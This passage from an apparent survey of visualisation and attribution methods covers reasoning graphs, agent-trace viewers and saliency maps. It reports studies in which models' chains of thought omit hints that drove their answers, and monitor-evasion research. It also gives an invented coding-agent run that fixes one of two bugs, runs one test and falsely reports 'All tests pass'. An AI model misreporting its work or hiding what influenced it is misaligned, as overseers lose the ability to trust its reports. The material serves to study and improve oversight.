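Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, had the same trouble with crossing lines and dropped node-link diagrams after testing one in a pilot with four experts. They found that, in dense chains, it had no advantage over reading from left to right or top to bottom. They kept two other layouts, a timeline and a set of nested boxes. In both, Gemini 2.5 Pro sorts the steps of a DeepSeek-R1 chain into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. Users can open a phase to see a summary of each part, and then the original text.

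Eighteen people used both layouts and the raw text, with a different question each time. They wrote somewhat better summaries of the model's strategy with the layouts than with the text, and found the boxes less demanding than the text. The layouts did not help them judge whether the answer was correct. Seventeen people judged correctly with the raw text, 17 with the boxes and 16 with the timeline. The questions were easy, so there was hardly any room for improvement.

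ReTrace is better at showing how much of a model's reasoning went to each kind of step. In one example, the model had to work out how many years passed between the end of a truce in 1410 and a peace treaty in 1422. That takes a single subtraction, but 88% of the steps in its reasoning were checks and revisions. The timeline shows readers that most of the text is repetition, but not whether any sentence in it is false.

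*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, a tool that lets users change a model's reasoning. GPT-4o divides DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought into a tree of topics and subtopics. Where the model has made an assumption about the user, such as their travel budget, Hippo stops adding to the tree and prompts the user for feedback. Users can also add, edit and delete nodes, and DeepSeek-R1 then writes a new answer from the edited reasoning.

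Sixteen participants compared Hippo with a version that showed the reasoning as editable text. They used both for ethical dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who don't want help. On a seven-point scale, they rated Hippo 6.00 and the text version 3.44 for making the logic easy to understand. They rated their awareness of the model's assumptions 6.25 with Hippo and 4.69 with the text. These ratings are opinions about dilemmas with no agreed answer, so they don't show whether Hippo helps people find mistakes. Hippo's lines also lead from a topic to its subtopics rather than from a premise to a conclusion. In a topic tree of the tile problem, "length" and "width" might be separate branches, and nothing would show that the area depends on both.

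Li, Shareghi and Collier's *ReasonGraph* (2025) draws flowcharts whose shape depends on the reasoning method. An ordinary chain of thought becomes a straight line, which shows little more than the order of the sentences. If the model revises its drafts, the flowchart has loops, and if it makes several attempts and compares the answers, the paths converge. These shapes make it easy to see which method the model used and where the alternatives separate.

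*Landscape of Thoughts* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; a different group from the one behind the tile graph) maps the steps of a model's reasoning without showing their wording. The tool works on multiple-choice questions. It measures how close each stage of the reasoning is to each possible answer, then plots the stages as points on a flat map using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points near each other. The maps can reveal chains of reasoning that wander or don't settle on an answer, and they help researchers compare models across a whole dataset. A user investigating one wrong answer would still have to go back to the text to find the mistake.

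### Influences that have no node

These tools all show only what the model wrote. Felder and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim with ReTrace about how accurately a reasoning chain represents the model's underlying process.

If the tile question came with a note saying that a colleague thinks the answer is 60, the model might settle on 60 because of the note, then write a conversion to 12 feet that leads to that answer. ReasonDiag would correctly mark the conversion as an error in the argument. But the note caused the wrong answer, and if the chain doesn't mention the note, the graph has no node for it. Someone who corrected the conversion might expect the model to get the next question right, when it would follow the next note as well.

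Researchers have tested for omissions like this since the early days of chain-of-thought prompting. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) put biases into their prompts, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always option A. These biases reduced accuracy by as much as 36%. The models gave plausible reasons for their wrong answers but hardly ever mentioned the bias.

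Later models trained specifically to reason also leave out things that affected their answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a large, detailed graph does not indicate a complete account.

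A test without planted hints gives much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. They looked for models that consistently gave and defended the same answer to both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on. The test misses the many omissions that don't lead to a contradiction. The same Claude model looks very unfaithful in the test with planted hints and almost perfectly consistent in this one, so no single omission rate applies to every graph.

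A model can follow a hint without writing anything down, but it may not be able to do a long calculation without writing out the steps. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their reasoning from an automatic checker when the task forced them to reason in writing. A premise graph of a long calculation is therefore more likely to show what produced the answer than a graph of the reasons for a quick judgement. All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so their figures may not hold for current models.

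With Hippo, a user could partly check whether a statement influenced the model's answer by deleting it and having the model answer again. If the answer stays the same after several attempts, the statement probably had little influence. Pang and colleagues did not test this use of their tool, and the check can't detect influences that the model never wrote down.

Many users can't see the full chain. Chen and colleagues compared seven providers in March 2026 and found that the apps from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI displayed only a summary of the reasoning, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral displayed the raw text. ReasonDiag can graph a summary that has enough steps, but the graph will lack whatever the summary leaves out, which may include the faulty step.

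### Finding a bad argument anyway

Even if a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, finding a flaw in it is a good reason not to rely on the answer. The floor is not 60 square feet, whether the model got 60 from the 12-foot conversion or added the conversion afterwards as a justification.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) test this point unusually directly in *Graphionale*, though they designed their study for a different purpose. They gave GPT-5.4 a puzzle and an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and had it argue for that answer. The argument can't have produced the answer, because the answer came first. Two coders checked 60 arguments that defended wrong answers and found a faulty conclusion in half of them and false or invented evidence in 43%. The arguments for correct answers had almost none of these faults.

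The researchers then showed arguments like these to 204 people, either as a graph or as text with the same content. On verbal logic puzzles, people who saw the graph were 14 percentage points less likely than those who read the text to accept a wrong argument, and 13 points more likely to replace it with the right answer. The improvement came from the hard puzzles. On visual pattern puzzles, people who saw the graph were 23 points less likely to correct the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues think this happened because readers had to check an abstract graph against an image that it wasn't connected to. They also warn that a graph can make flawed reasoning look more credible.

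A graph can expose a bad argument only if the written reasoning contains one. Suppose that a model recommends one of two equally qualified job applicants because of the applicant's name, then lists other reasons that are all true and relevant. ReasonDiag would draw the whole chain in green, because a web search would confirm every fact and every step would follow from its premises.

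## Diagrams of what an agent did

A graph of a model's reasoning can contain only what the model wrote. An agent also acts, and the software around the model logs each action as it happens. A diagram drawn from this log is more reliable about what happened than one drawn from the model's reasoning. The cause of a failure is harder to establish, and diagrams that show it still depend on a model's judgement.

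### What an agent trace contains

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) divides each step of an agent trace into four parts: the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action carried out, and the result. The model writes the first two. The other two normally come from ordinary software, which logs a command and its output whether or not they match the model's account. If an agent reports that it ran the tests, a reader can check the log for a test command.

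Many agent failures are visible only in the trace. A traditional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but Huo and colleagues point out that an agent can make a bad early decision, carry on, and deliver a wrong result many steps later. The trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

Users seem to want to see what an agent did. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents before designing a trace viewer called VibeTrace. The users doubted the summaries that agents write about their own work and preferred observable actions.

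### What the log leaves out

The biggest gap in these diagrams is the agent's reason for choosing an action. If an agent runs one of two test files, the log shows the command, but not whether the model overlooked the other file, judged it irrelevant or expected it to fail. The reasoning logged next to the command may give a motive, but it is no more reliable than any other chain of thought.

When a tool reports that an edit succeeded, this means only that the file has changed, and the change may still be wrong.

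The log can be incomplete. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's work through hooks, which are points where the agent's software signals an event such as the start of a tool call. Hooks may miss some kinds of tool use, so the system also copies the full transcript of the session and marks any entries it can't interpret.

Graph of Trace, a viewer for scientific agents by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), relies mainly on the agent's own account of its work rather than on a software log. The agent reports each subtask when it finishes, and a second model, the monitor, turns the report into a node and decides which earlier nodes it depends on. If the agent skips a report, the graph has a gap. The agent is also instructed not to make reports for debugging, so failed attempts may never appear.

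### Six events from a failed coding task

Suppose that a flooring shop's program converts inches to feet by dividing by 10, once for the width of a floor and once for the length. The shop asks a coding agent to correct the program and run all the tests. The log of this invented run has six events:

1. The agent reads `floor.py` and gets the code, with both wrong conversions.
2. It lists the tests and gets two names, `test_width.py` and `test_length.py`.
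3. It edits `floor.py` so that the width is divided by 12. The file saves correctly.
4. It runs `test_width.py` and saves the output as `result.txt`.
5. It opens `result.txt`, which says "4 passed".
6. It tells the user, "Fixed. All tests pass."

The length is still wrong, so the task has failed, although no call returned an error. Here is the run with two edges added:

```
1  read floor.py
2  list tests (finds two files)
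3  edit floor.py (width only)
4  run test_width.py  ------------+ - - - - +
                                  |         :
5  open result.txt  <-------------+         :

:
6  "Fixed. All tests pass."  < - - - - - - -+

solid:   recorded (event 5 opened the file that event 4 saved)
dashed:  inferred (skipping a test led to the false claim)
```

The solid line is a *recorded edge*, a connection that the log shows. Here, one call used another's output. A program can draw the edge by matching the file name, and a reader can check it by looking at the two entries.

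The dashed line is an *inferred edge*, a judgement that one event led to another. It is a reasonable guess, because the other test would have failed and might have stopped the agent from claiming success. But the agent might have written the same sentence anyway because it was about to run out of steps. The six entries fit both explanations, and to choose between them someone would have to change event 4 and rerun the agent from there.

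### From a trace to a causal error graph

*From Anomalies to Failures* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed method for drawing such judgements, the *causal error graph*. It distinguishes anomalies, errors and failures, which many diagnostic tools lump together. An anomaly is an irregularity that did not cause the failure, such as a repeated call. An error is a wrong step that helped cause the failure, and the failure is the bad outcome. In the flooring run, saving the test output to a file and then opening it might count as an anomaly. The errors are the half-finished edit at event 3, the skipped test at event 4 and the false claim at event 6. The failure is that the program still gets lengths wrong.

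Yang and colleagues' tool, CEG-Agent, is itself an agent. It builds the graph roughly as follows:

1. A program normalises the trace. It converts messages from different AI providers into the same units, each with a thought, an action and an observation, and keeps them in order.
2. A language model identifies the failure. There is usually one, and never more than three.
3. The model proposes errors that could explain the failure. It ties each one to an event and assigns it one of eight mechanisms, such as planning, execution or omission.
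4. The model links the errors. One error can cause another, amplify another or contribute directly to the failure.
5. The model lists the anomalies, which stay outside the causal links.
6. A program repairs structural faults, such as a link to a node that doesn't exist. A model acting as critic can then correct the content, for up to two rounds by default.

A reader finds where a failure began by following the causal links back to an error with no earlier cause, called a root. In the flooring run, one path goes from the wrong length back to the edit at event 3. Another goes back to the claim at event 6, which ended the work too early, and then to the skipped test at event 4. The run therefore has two roots. A developer who made the agent run every test would still have to find out why it corrected only one of two identical mistakes.

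Root errors are a minority in real traces too. The 100 reference graphs that Yang and colleagues use for testing contain 391 errors, of which 130 are roots and 155 are consequences of earlier errors. The remaining 106 amplify other errors or are amplified by them.

The format requires every error in a valid graph to have a path to a failure, so the finished graph always looks like a complete explanation, even if the model missed the real cause.

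### How well the causal links hold up

Yang and colleagues tested CEG-Agent on failed runs by the model GLM-4.6 in customer service, coding and web research. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, drafted each reference graph and revised it after a separate AI review. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex then raised objections and made changes until neither had further objections. Of 150 candidate runs, 100 got through this process. The graphs average 35 events, four errors and between seven and eight causal links.

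The baselines were the same two coding agents without the special tools. In one version, they received the raw trace and a description of the graph format. In the other, a program had already divided the trace into ordered events. CEG-Agent used the same models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

Of the two scores, the relaxed one gives credit for errors with similar descriptions at corresponding points in the run. The exact score counts an error only if its event and mechanism match those in the reference graph, and a causal link only if the errors at both ends match. All figures are percentages.

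| System | Relaxed score | Exact score | Exact score, links between errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, raw trace | 45.8 | 13.9 | 1.0 |
| Claude Code, ordered events | 49.6 | 19.3 | 1.1 |
| CEG-Agent with Claude | 51.6 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| Codex, raw trace | 32.0 | 11.7 | 0.0 |
| Codex, ordered events | 32.9 | 10.4 | 0.0 |
| CEG-Agent with GPT-5.5 | 46.5 | 16.9 | 1.5 |

CEG-Agent scores highest with both models, narrowly with Claude and by a wide margin with GPT-5.5. But the relaxed scores overstate how well the systems do, because about ten points come from splitting the trace into events and keeping the graph internally consistent, which nearly every system does almost perfectly. The best system scores 2% on the links that make the graph causal, shown in the last column.

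That figure is low partly because it is hard to agree on causes. Eight experts with graduate training in computer science drew their own consensus graphs for the same 100 runs. Measured against the experts' graphs, the AI-made reference graphs scored only 20% on links between errors under exact scoring, and 58% on causal links under relaxed scoring. The best system's score hardly improves when the experts' graphs are used as the reference, reaching 2.3%.

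The Claude version of CEG-Agent leads the GPT-5.5 version by 3.6 points on the exact score when the AI-made graphs are the reference, but by only 0.2 points when the experts' graphs are. Claude Opus 4.7 also drafted the AI-made graphs, which may explain the larger lead.

A more worrying result is that CEG-Agent, which is built to diagram causes, seems to propose them even when the evidence is weak. In 15 failed runs, the reference graphs contain no errors because the annotating systems could not find a cause in the trace. CEG-Agent with Claude proposed at least one error in 14 of these runs, while Claude Code with ordered events did so in only four. Some of the proposed errors may be real, since the runs did fail.

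Yang and colleagues also tested whether hints taken from the reference graphs help an agent succeed on a second attempt more often than a generic note to try again. One hint named only the failure, and the other listed the causal errors. The numbers are small. In customer service, agents did best with the failure alone, succeeding in 33 of 36 attempts, against 29 with the causal errors and 28 with the generic note. In web research, five of 29 attempts succeeded with the causal errors, three with the failure alone and two with the generic note. In coding, either hint raised the successes from five to six out of 35.

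### From a claim back to its evidence

Unlike a causal error graph, which starts from a failure, LEDGER starts from a claim, so it can also be used on runs that did not fail. Kim and colleagues designed LEDGER for people who receive an agent's finished report or code and need to know what supports it.

The prototype runs alongside Codex. A program turns the session into ordered records, and a shared identifier ties each tool call to its result. A tracer model then groups the records into units of work, and the units into phases such as inspection and validation. Files, plots, code changes and other things a reader can open become separate nodes. The tracer model also draws labelled edges. For example, a step "uses" a file or "produces" a table, and a finding "supports" a claim.

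In the flooring run, a reader would start at "All tests pass" and follow the edges back to `result.txt`, then to the command that produced it. That command includes only one of the two test files, so the reader can see that the claim lacks support without having to work out why the agent skipped the other file.

One of Kim and colleagues' two case studies involves a similar gap between a claim and its support. Codex added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks, and the function passed its tests. Codex then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final message reported one passing test run. The graph separates the two stages, so a reader can see that the first run covered the main behaviour and the later test covered the safeguard.

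These are demonstrations by the system's designers, who did not measure how many edges are right or study users. Even the "uses" edges come from the tracer model, which extracts file names from commands and their output. Better logging could record many of those edges directly, but not the "supports" edges, because the reader is trying to decide whether the evidence is good enough for the claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the tracer's choices can be wrong, and the interface keeps the original records available for checking.

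### Why recorded and inferred edges should look different

The reference graphs from Yang and colleagues average about 45 edges each. Around 34 only show the order of events, and a program draws them. Another four link an error to an event. A program draws these too, but only after the annotating systems have decided which event is to blame. The remaining seven or eight are causal. If all the edges look alike, the 34 that are almost certainly right make the other 11 look more reliable than they are.

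Readers also need to check the two kinds of edge in different ways. Opening the log entries at both ends is enough to check a recorded edge. An inferred edge can be false even when both entries are accurate, so readers have to look for another explanation. Drawing recorded edges as solid lines and inferred ones as dashed lines would show which check is needed. Kim and colleagues recommend that future systems make this kind of visual distinction and also mark uncertainty and missing support.

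Existing viewers vary in how clearly they separate order in time from causal dependence. In VibeTrace, arrows between actions stand for both, so a reader can't tell from an arrow alone which is meant. *TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a tool for examining agents that repair software, separates the two better. It splits each step into a thought, an action and a result, with plain edges to show their order. People then label the other edges by hand. For example, if a test fails and the agent's next thought draws the wrong conclusion from it, they label the edge "misinterpretation". These edges are still inferred, but a person has read the text at both ends. Labelling by hand is slow, and Sajadi and colleagues cite an earlier project in which labelling 14,000 such pairs from 120 runs took months.

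### What users made of the trace viewers

Of VibeTrace, TraceView and Graph of Trace, only VibeTrace has been compared with a plain log in a controlled study. Yan and colleagues took excerpts from ten real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question for each about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. Twenty people with experience of coding agents each answered five questions using VibeTrace's diagrams and five using the text log of OpenCode, the coding agent VibeTrace is built on. Half the participants had the formats swapped.

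Participants got 95% of the answers right with the diagrams and 76% with the log. They also took less than half as long with the diagrams, 44.0 seconds per question against 99.7. Both differences were statistically significant. The result is strong for a small study, but the questions suited the diagrams in some ways. The excerpts were short enough for a quick answer, and the multiple-choice format gave people a list of possible causes, which someone investigating a real failure would not have.

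Part of the advantage may come from VibeTrace colouring failed actions red, which helps when a tool returns an error. The flooring run would have no red nodes, because every call succeeded. Red can also mark something harmless. In one session Yan and colleagues describe, a user found three red nodes in a long research task. The first was a web search that had hit a usage limit, and later searches worked normally. The other two occurred because the agent lacked permission to write files, so it couldn't produce the web page he wanted. He learned this from a written summary at the final node, which was in effect a text error report.

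VibeTrace also lets users select an earlier action, give a new instruction and continue from there on a separate branch, keeping the work done up to that point. One user disliked the colours the agent had chosen for a meal-planning app, so he went back to just before it started building and told it to settle the design first. The agent then asked him about styles and colours.

The controlled study did not cover this feature. Eight experts tried it in a separate study without a comparison group and gave VibeTrace 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. Yan and colleagues also tested whether an agent could learn from corrections, and the share of coding tasks it solved rose from 65% to 68%. But the corrections were stock messages that an automatic checker triggered, so the test provides little evidence of how well people steer an agent with the diagram.

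Gao and colleagues had five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology use Graph of Trace in seven cases where an agent reproduced research from their fields. The experts rated its usability 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for working from the raw dialogue, logs and source code. These ratings only compare opinions, since nobody was timed or given questions to answer with the raw material alone.

The experts also judged 120 of the 125 edges correct. This is far better than the scores for causal error graphs, but the task is easier. An edge in Graph of Trace means that one piece of work depends on another, not that one mistake caused another, and the experts were assessing edges already on the screen. When the agent began a new line of work after a long run, the monitor sometimes attached it to the end of the previous one. This made independent experiments appear to depend on each other, which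 could mislead someone looking for the source of an error.

Sajadi and colleagues asked five computer science researchers to try TraceView on a sample repair run and fill in a survey. Asked whether the tool was more efficient than raw logs, all five answered 4 or 5 out of 5, but the study had no plain-log condition for comparison. Scores for whether the graph could be understood without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. Participants had trouble with diagonal edges and with nodes labelled only "T0" or "A0", and they asked for short summaries on the nodes. If a model wrote those summaries, they would need the same checking as any other text it produces.

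## Highlighting the parts of an input that mattered

An agent trace can show that a model opened a file, but not which lines of the file affected its next step. Highlighting can help by marking the parts of an input that influenced an output, such as words in a question or regions of a photograph.

Computed highlights come from gradients or from removing parts of the input, and declared highlights come from the model's own markup.

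### How Grad-CAM colours a photograph

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the best-known ways to compute a saliency map. The method was designed for convolutional networks, image classifiers that pass small pattern detectors over a picture. Each detector produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern appears in each place. Grad-CAM normally uses the last layer of these maps, where the patterns are fairly complex but can still be located in the picture.

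To explain a score for "cat", the software takes four steps:

1. For every cell of every feature map, it calculates the gradient of the cat score, which is how fast the score would change if the number in that cell rose slightly.
2. It averages the gradients over each map. The average is the map's weight.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight and adds the maps together, cell by cell.
4. It replaces negative totals with zero.

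In symbols, with *y* for the class score, *A_k* for feature map *k*, *Z* for the number of cells in a map and *L* for the finished saliency map:

```
α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j  ∂y / ∂A_k(i, j)

L   = max(0, Σ_k α_k A_k)
```

Suppose a network has only two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns. One responds to pointed ears and the other to a dog's muzzle.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
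|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear map, values | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
| Ear map, gradients | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Muzzle map, values | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | |
| Muzzle map, gradients | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Weighted sum | 8 | −3 | 3 | −2 | |
| Negatives set to zero | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 | |

The weights are 2 for ears and −1 for muzzles, so the top left cell gets 2 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 8. The finished map colours the left side of the photograph, most strongly at the top.

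Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these probably belong to other categories, and they found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted other objects too. As a result, the map doesn't show that the muzzle counted against "cat", which could matter when the answer is wrong. A variant of the method reverses the sign of the gradients to show the opposing evidence. Here it would give 0 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row.

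For two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the original map is a 14 by 14 grid. Software stretches it to cover the photograph, so smooth edges in the colouring don't mean that the measurement was precise.

### A location is not a reason

A saliency map shows where the influential regions are, but not what the network detected there or why it mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a network that labels an animal "tiger cat". Their Grad-CAM map highlights the cat, but it is too coarse to show why the network predicted that kind of cat. When they combine Grad-CAM with a finer method that works on single pixels, the result highlights stripes, pointed ears and eyes. Even then, a person has to recognise the stripes and guess that they were what mattered.

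The map also depends on the class the user asks about. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. They present this as a strength of the method, but it also means that a sensible map can accompany an absurd prediction, and someone who saw only the cat map would not know that the network had predicted an airliner.

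The location a map highlights can still help explain a classifier's errors. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 photographs of each from a search engine. It was accurate on other photographs from the same source but reached only 82% in a later test. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the network was relying on gender. The training photographs supported this, since 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, a retrained network reached 90% on a more balanced test. The maps alone could not have shown that the network relied on gender, because they might have looked much the same if it had relied on surgical masks.

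Different calculations can also give different maps. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with the slower method of covering one patch of the image at a time and measuring the change in the score. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, on a scale where 1 means the same order of importance and 0 means no relation. Three competing methods had lower correlations, between 0.168 and 0.220, but 0.254 is still low for two measurements of the same decision.

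### Leaving out one part of the text

*Leave-one-out scoring* is the text equivalent of covering a patch of an image. It removes one word or sentence at a time and measures how much less likely the model's output becomes. It needs only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, while Grad-CAM needs gradients.

This example uses the version of the tile question that includes a colleague's note suggesting 60, and assumes that the model answers without writing out any reasoning. The score for each part of the prompt is the natural logarithm of the probability of "60" given the whole prompt, minus the logarithm of that probability with the part removed. The probabilities are invented.

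| Part removed | Probability of "60" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | |
| "A colleague thinks the answer is 60." | 0.05 | 2.77 |
| The numbers of tiles | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| "The tiles are white." | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| "Check your unit conversions." | 0.90 | −0.12 |

The strongest highlight would fall on the note. A premise graph would not show the note's influence if the model never mentioned it. The negative score means the advice about conversions made the wrong answer slightly less likely.

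To analyse errors, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored each word of a film review by its effect on the probability of the correct label, rather than the label the model chose. A negative score marks a word that lowered that probability. Removing "revelatory" from the unfavourable review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" improved the model's prediction, as did removing "bonehead" from a favourable review that called a film the "smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". These highlights are closer to an error report than highlights of the words that supported the model's output, but producing them requires knowing the correct label.

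Leave-one-out scoring can miss influences that duplicate each other. If two colleagues had each left a note suggesting 60, removing either note might change nothing, and both would score near zero even though together they decided the answer.

### Following influence through the reasoning

The method has a different problem when the model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written "5 × 12 =", it will almost certainly write 60 next, whether or not the note is still in the prompt. The note's direct effect on the answer would therefore score close to zero, even though the note may have led the model to write 12.

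In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) score the reasoning steps as well as the answer. Their graphs link words or sentences, unlike the graphs of a model's internal features that are usually called attribution graphs. For each sentence the model generates, they use leave-one-out or another scoring method to estimate the influence of everything before it. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest to add up to 1. Then they multiply the scaled scores along each path from the prompt to the answer and add the products.

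Suppose that the conversion to 12 feet owes 0.8 to the note and 0.2 to the tile measurements. The answer owes 0.9 to the conversion, 0.1 to the measurements and nothing directly to the note. The totals are:

```
note:          0   + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72
measurements:  0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28
```

The note's influence rises from zero to nearly three quarters. For a long chain, the matrix formula *A*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹ adds up the influence along all paths at once, where *A* is the table of direct shares and *I* is the identity matrix.

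Walker and Ewetz describe this as an abstraction, not a direct reading of the model's internal computation. The calculation assumes that influence passes along the chain in fixed proportions, and it hides anything that made the output less likely, such as the advice about conversions. Because the shares always add to 1, some part of the prompt gets a strong highlight even if no part had much effect.

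The method beat direct scoring in every deletion test that Walker and Ewetz ran, by 11% on average for fact retrieval and long questions and by 16% for school maths. The 40% gain in their abstract comes from a different measure, based on whether the highlights cover all the sentences a person would need to solve the problem. This measure is doubtful for studying errors, because if a model goes wrong by ignoring a necessary sentence, a faithful highlight would lose points for correctly leaving that sentence unmarked.

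*Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to models that take images as well as text. In one example, the image patch showing an officer's cap ranks 164th of 176 by direct influence. It rises to 51st if the software follows the strongest path through the written reasoning, and to second if the software adds up all the paths, including those through words such as "wearing" and "badge". A saliency map would look quite different under each method, although the model and its answer are the same.

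When one ranking covers both text and image, text can also fill the top places. When a model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, two earlier methods ranked no part of the photograph among the ten most influential items, which included option letters and punctuation. Yuan and colleagues correct for this by blanking out the whole image, the whole prompt and then both, to estimate how much the response depends on each. They then rescale the image scores to match, which brings seven image patches into the top ten.

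*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of each sentence on every later one. For a five-sentence prompt and 150 sentences of reasoning, its basic method needs about 155 runs of the model. These runs only measure how likely the existing text becomes when one sentence is removed, so they can't show what the model would have written instead. It might have made a different argument and reached a different answer. Finding out requires generating new text from the point of the removal, which takes far more computation.

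The sentences that most influence a model's reasoning may not be the ones a reader would check. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) found that a few sentences have an outsized effect on the reasoning that follows, and that these typically make a plan or backtrack from an earlier attempt. ReasonDiag drops many sentences like these from its premise graph because they contain no claim to verify.

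### Highlights that the model writes

A declared highlight needs no access to gradients or probabilities, only a prompt. Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025), in *HoT*, call their method Highlighted Chain of Thought. The model first repeats the question with numbered tags around the key facts, then writes its answer with the same tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns each number into a colour. For the tile question, a model that made the usual mistake might write:

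```
A floor is <fact1>10 six-inch tiles wide</fact1> and
<fact2>20 six-inch tiles long</fact2>. What is its area
in <fact3>square feet</fact3>?

<fact1>10 tiles of 6 inches</fact1> make 60 inches, or 5 feet.
<fact2>20 tiles of 6 inches</fact2> make 120 inches, or 12 feet.
The area is 5 × 12 = 60 <fact3>square feet</fact3>.
```

Every tag is in the right place and every tagged fact is accurate. The error, "12 feet", is outside the tags because it isn't a fact from the question. Like the linked colours in Zhou and colleagues' interface, the tags help a reader check whether the model copied the facts correctly, but not whether its reasoning is sound. They also show whether the model left a tagged fact out of its answer.

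The model learns the format from eight examples in the prompt. To produce these, Nguyen and colleagues first tagged 15 questions and answers by hand, marking a phrase as a fact if the question would be unanswerable without it. They cite leave-one-out scoring as the principle, but they relied on a person's judgment of whether the question still made sense and did not measure the effect on a model. GPT-4o then tagged eight examples from each dataset, using the 15 as a pattern.

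Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on 22 tasks with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Accuracy was on average 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than with an ordinary chain of thought in arithmetic, question answering, logic and long or difficult problems. The gain was larger on puzzles with an unusual condition, which models tend to overlook. In one, the task is to find the maximum of an expression, but the value of every variable is given, so the only possible answer is 0. Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored those values in its ordinary reasoning but used them when it had to tag them. The paper reports a gain of 11.38 points for this group, but one of its baseline averages is wrong (40.50 instead of 50.04), so the correct gain is about 9.0 points.

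The gain in accuracy doesn't establish that the tags show what the model relied on. Some of the gain may come from repeating the question. Over 17 benchmarks with two Gemini models, repetition alone raised average accuracy from 85.4% to 85.9%, and the full method raised it to 87.2%. In another test, Nguyen and colleagues scrambled the tags in the examples. The models still did 1.21 points better than with an ordinary chain of thought, perhaps because they kept tagging sensibly despite the examples. Newer models may gain less, or nothing, from the technique. Readers also accepted more wrong answers when they saw the highlights.

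### Asking the model or measuring it

Wei and colleagues asked models to rank the earlier sentences that mattered most for each part of their output, then compared these rankings with leave-one-out rankings, which are made by removing one sentence at a time and measuring the effect. They scored each ranking by removing its top-ranked sentences and measuring how much less likely that part of the output became. On school maths problems, a small Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to reason scored 88.7 for its own rankings, or 107.3 when the prompt included a worked example. Leave-one-out scores reached 231.0.

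This test favours the computed scores, because both rely on removal. That bias doesn't affect a comparison between a model's ranking of its own reasoning and an outsider's. Wei and colleagues also asked GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, to rank the sentences. On the same maths problems, with a worked example, its rankings of the Llama model's reasoning scored 135.8, above the Llama model's own 107.3. On four other sets of problems, sometimes the large model's rankings scored higher, and sometimes those of the model that wrote the reasoning, or of a close relative, did. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether models have any special knowledge of what influenced them.

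*Attentive Explanations* (2016) describes a system that answers a question about an image, writes a justification and highlights the evidence. The highlights come from attention, the internal weights that set how much each region counts. The paper also reports that the model need not attend to the same evidence when it decides on an answer and when it justifies that answer. A highlight taken from the justification stage therefore measures how the model produced the justification, which may differ from how it reached the answer. A later version of the system, described in *Multimodal Explanations* (2018), highlighted evidence more accurately after training on explanations written by people. That training makes the highlighted regions more likely to look sensible, whether or not they influenced the answer.

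Deleting parts of the input can test a declared highlight. If the tags in the tile answer mark its real causes, deleting the number of tiles should change the answer more than deleting the colleague's untagged note. If the model still answers 60 without the number of tiles but not without the note, the tags omit the main cause.

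## Graphs of a model's internal computation

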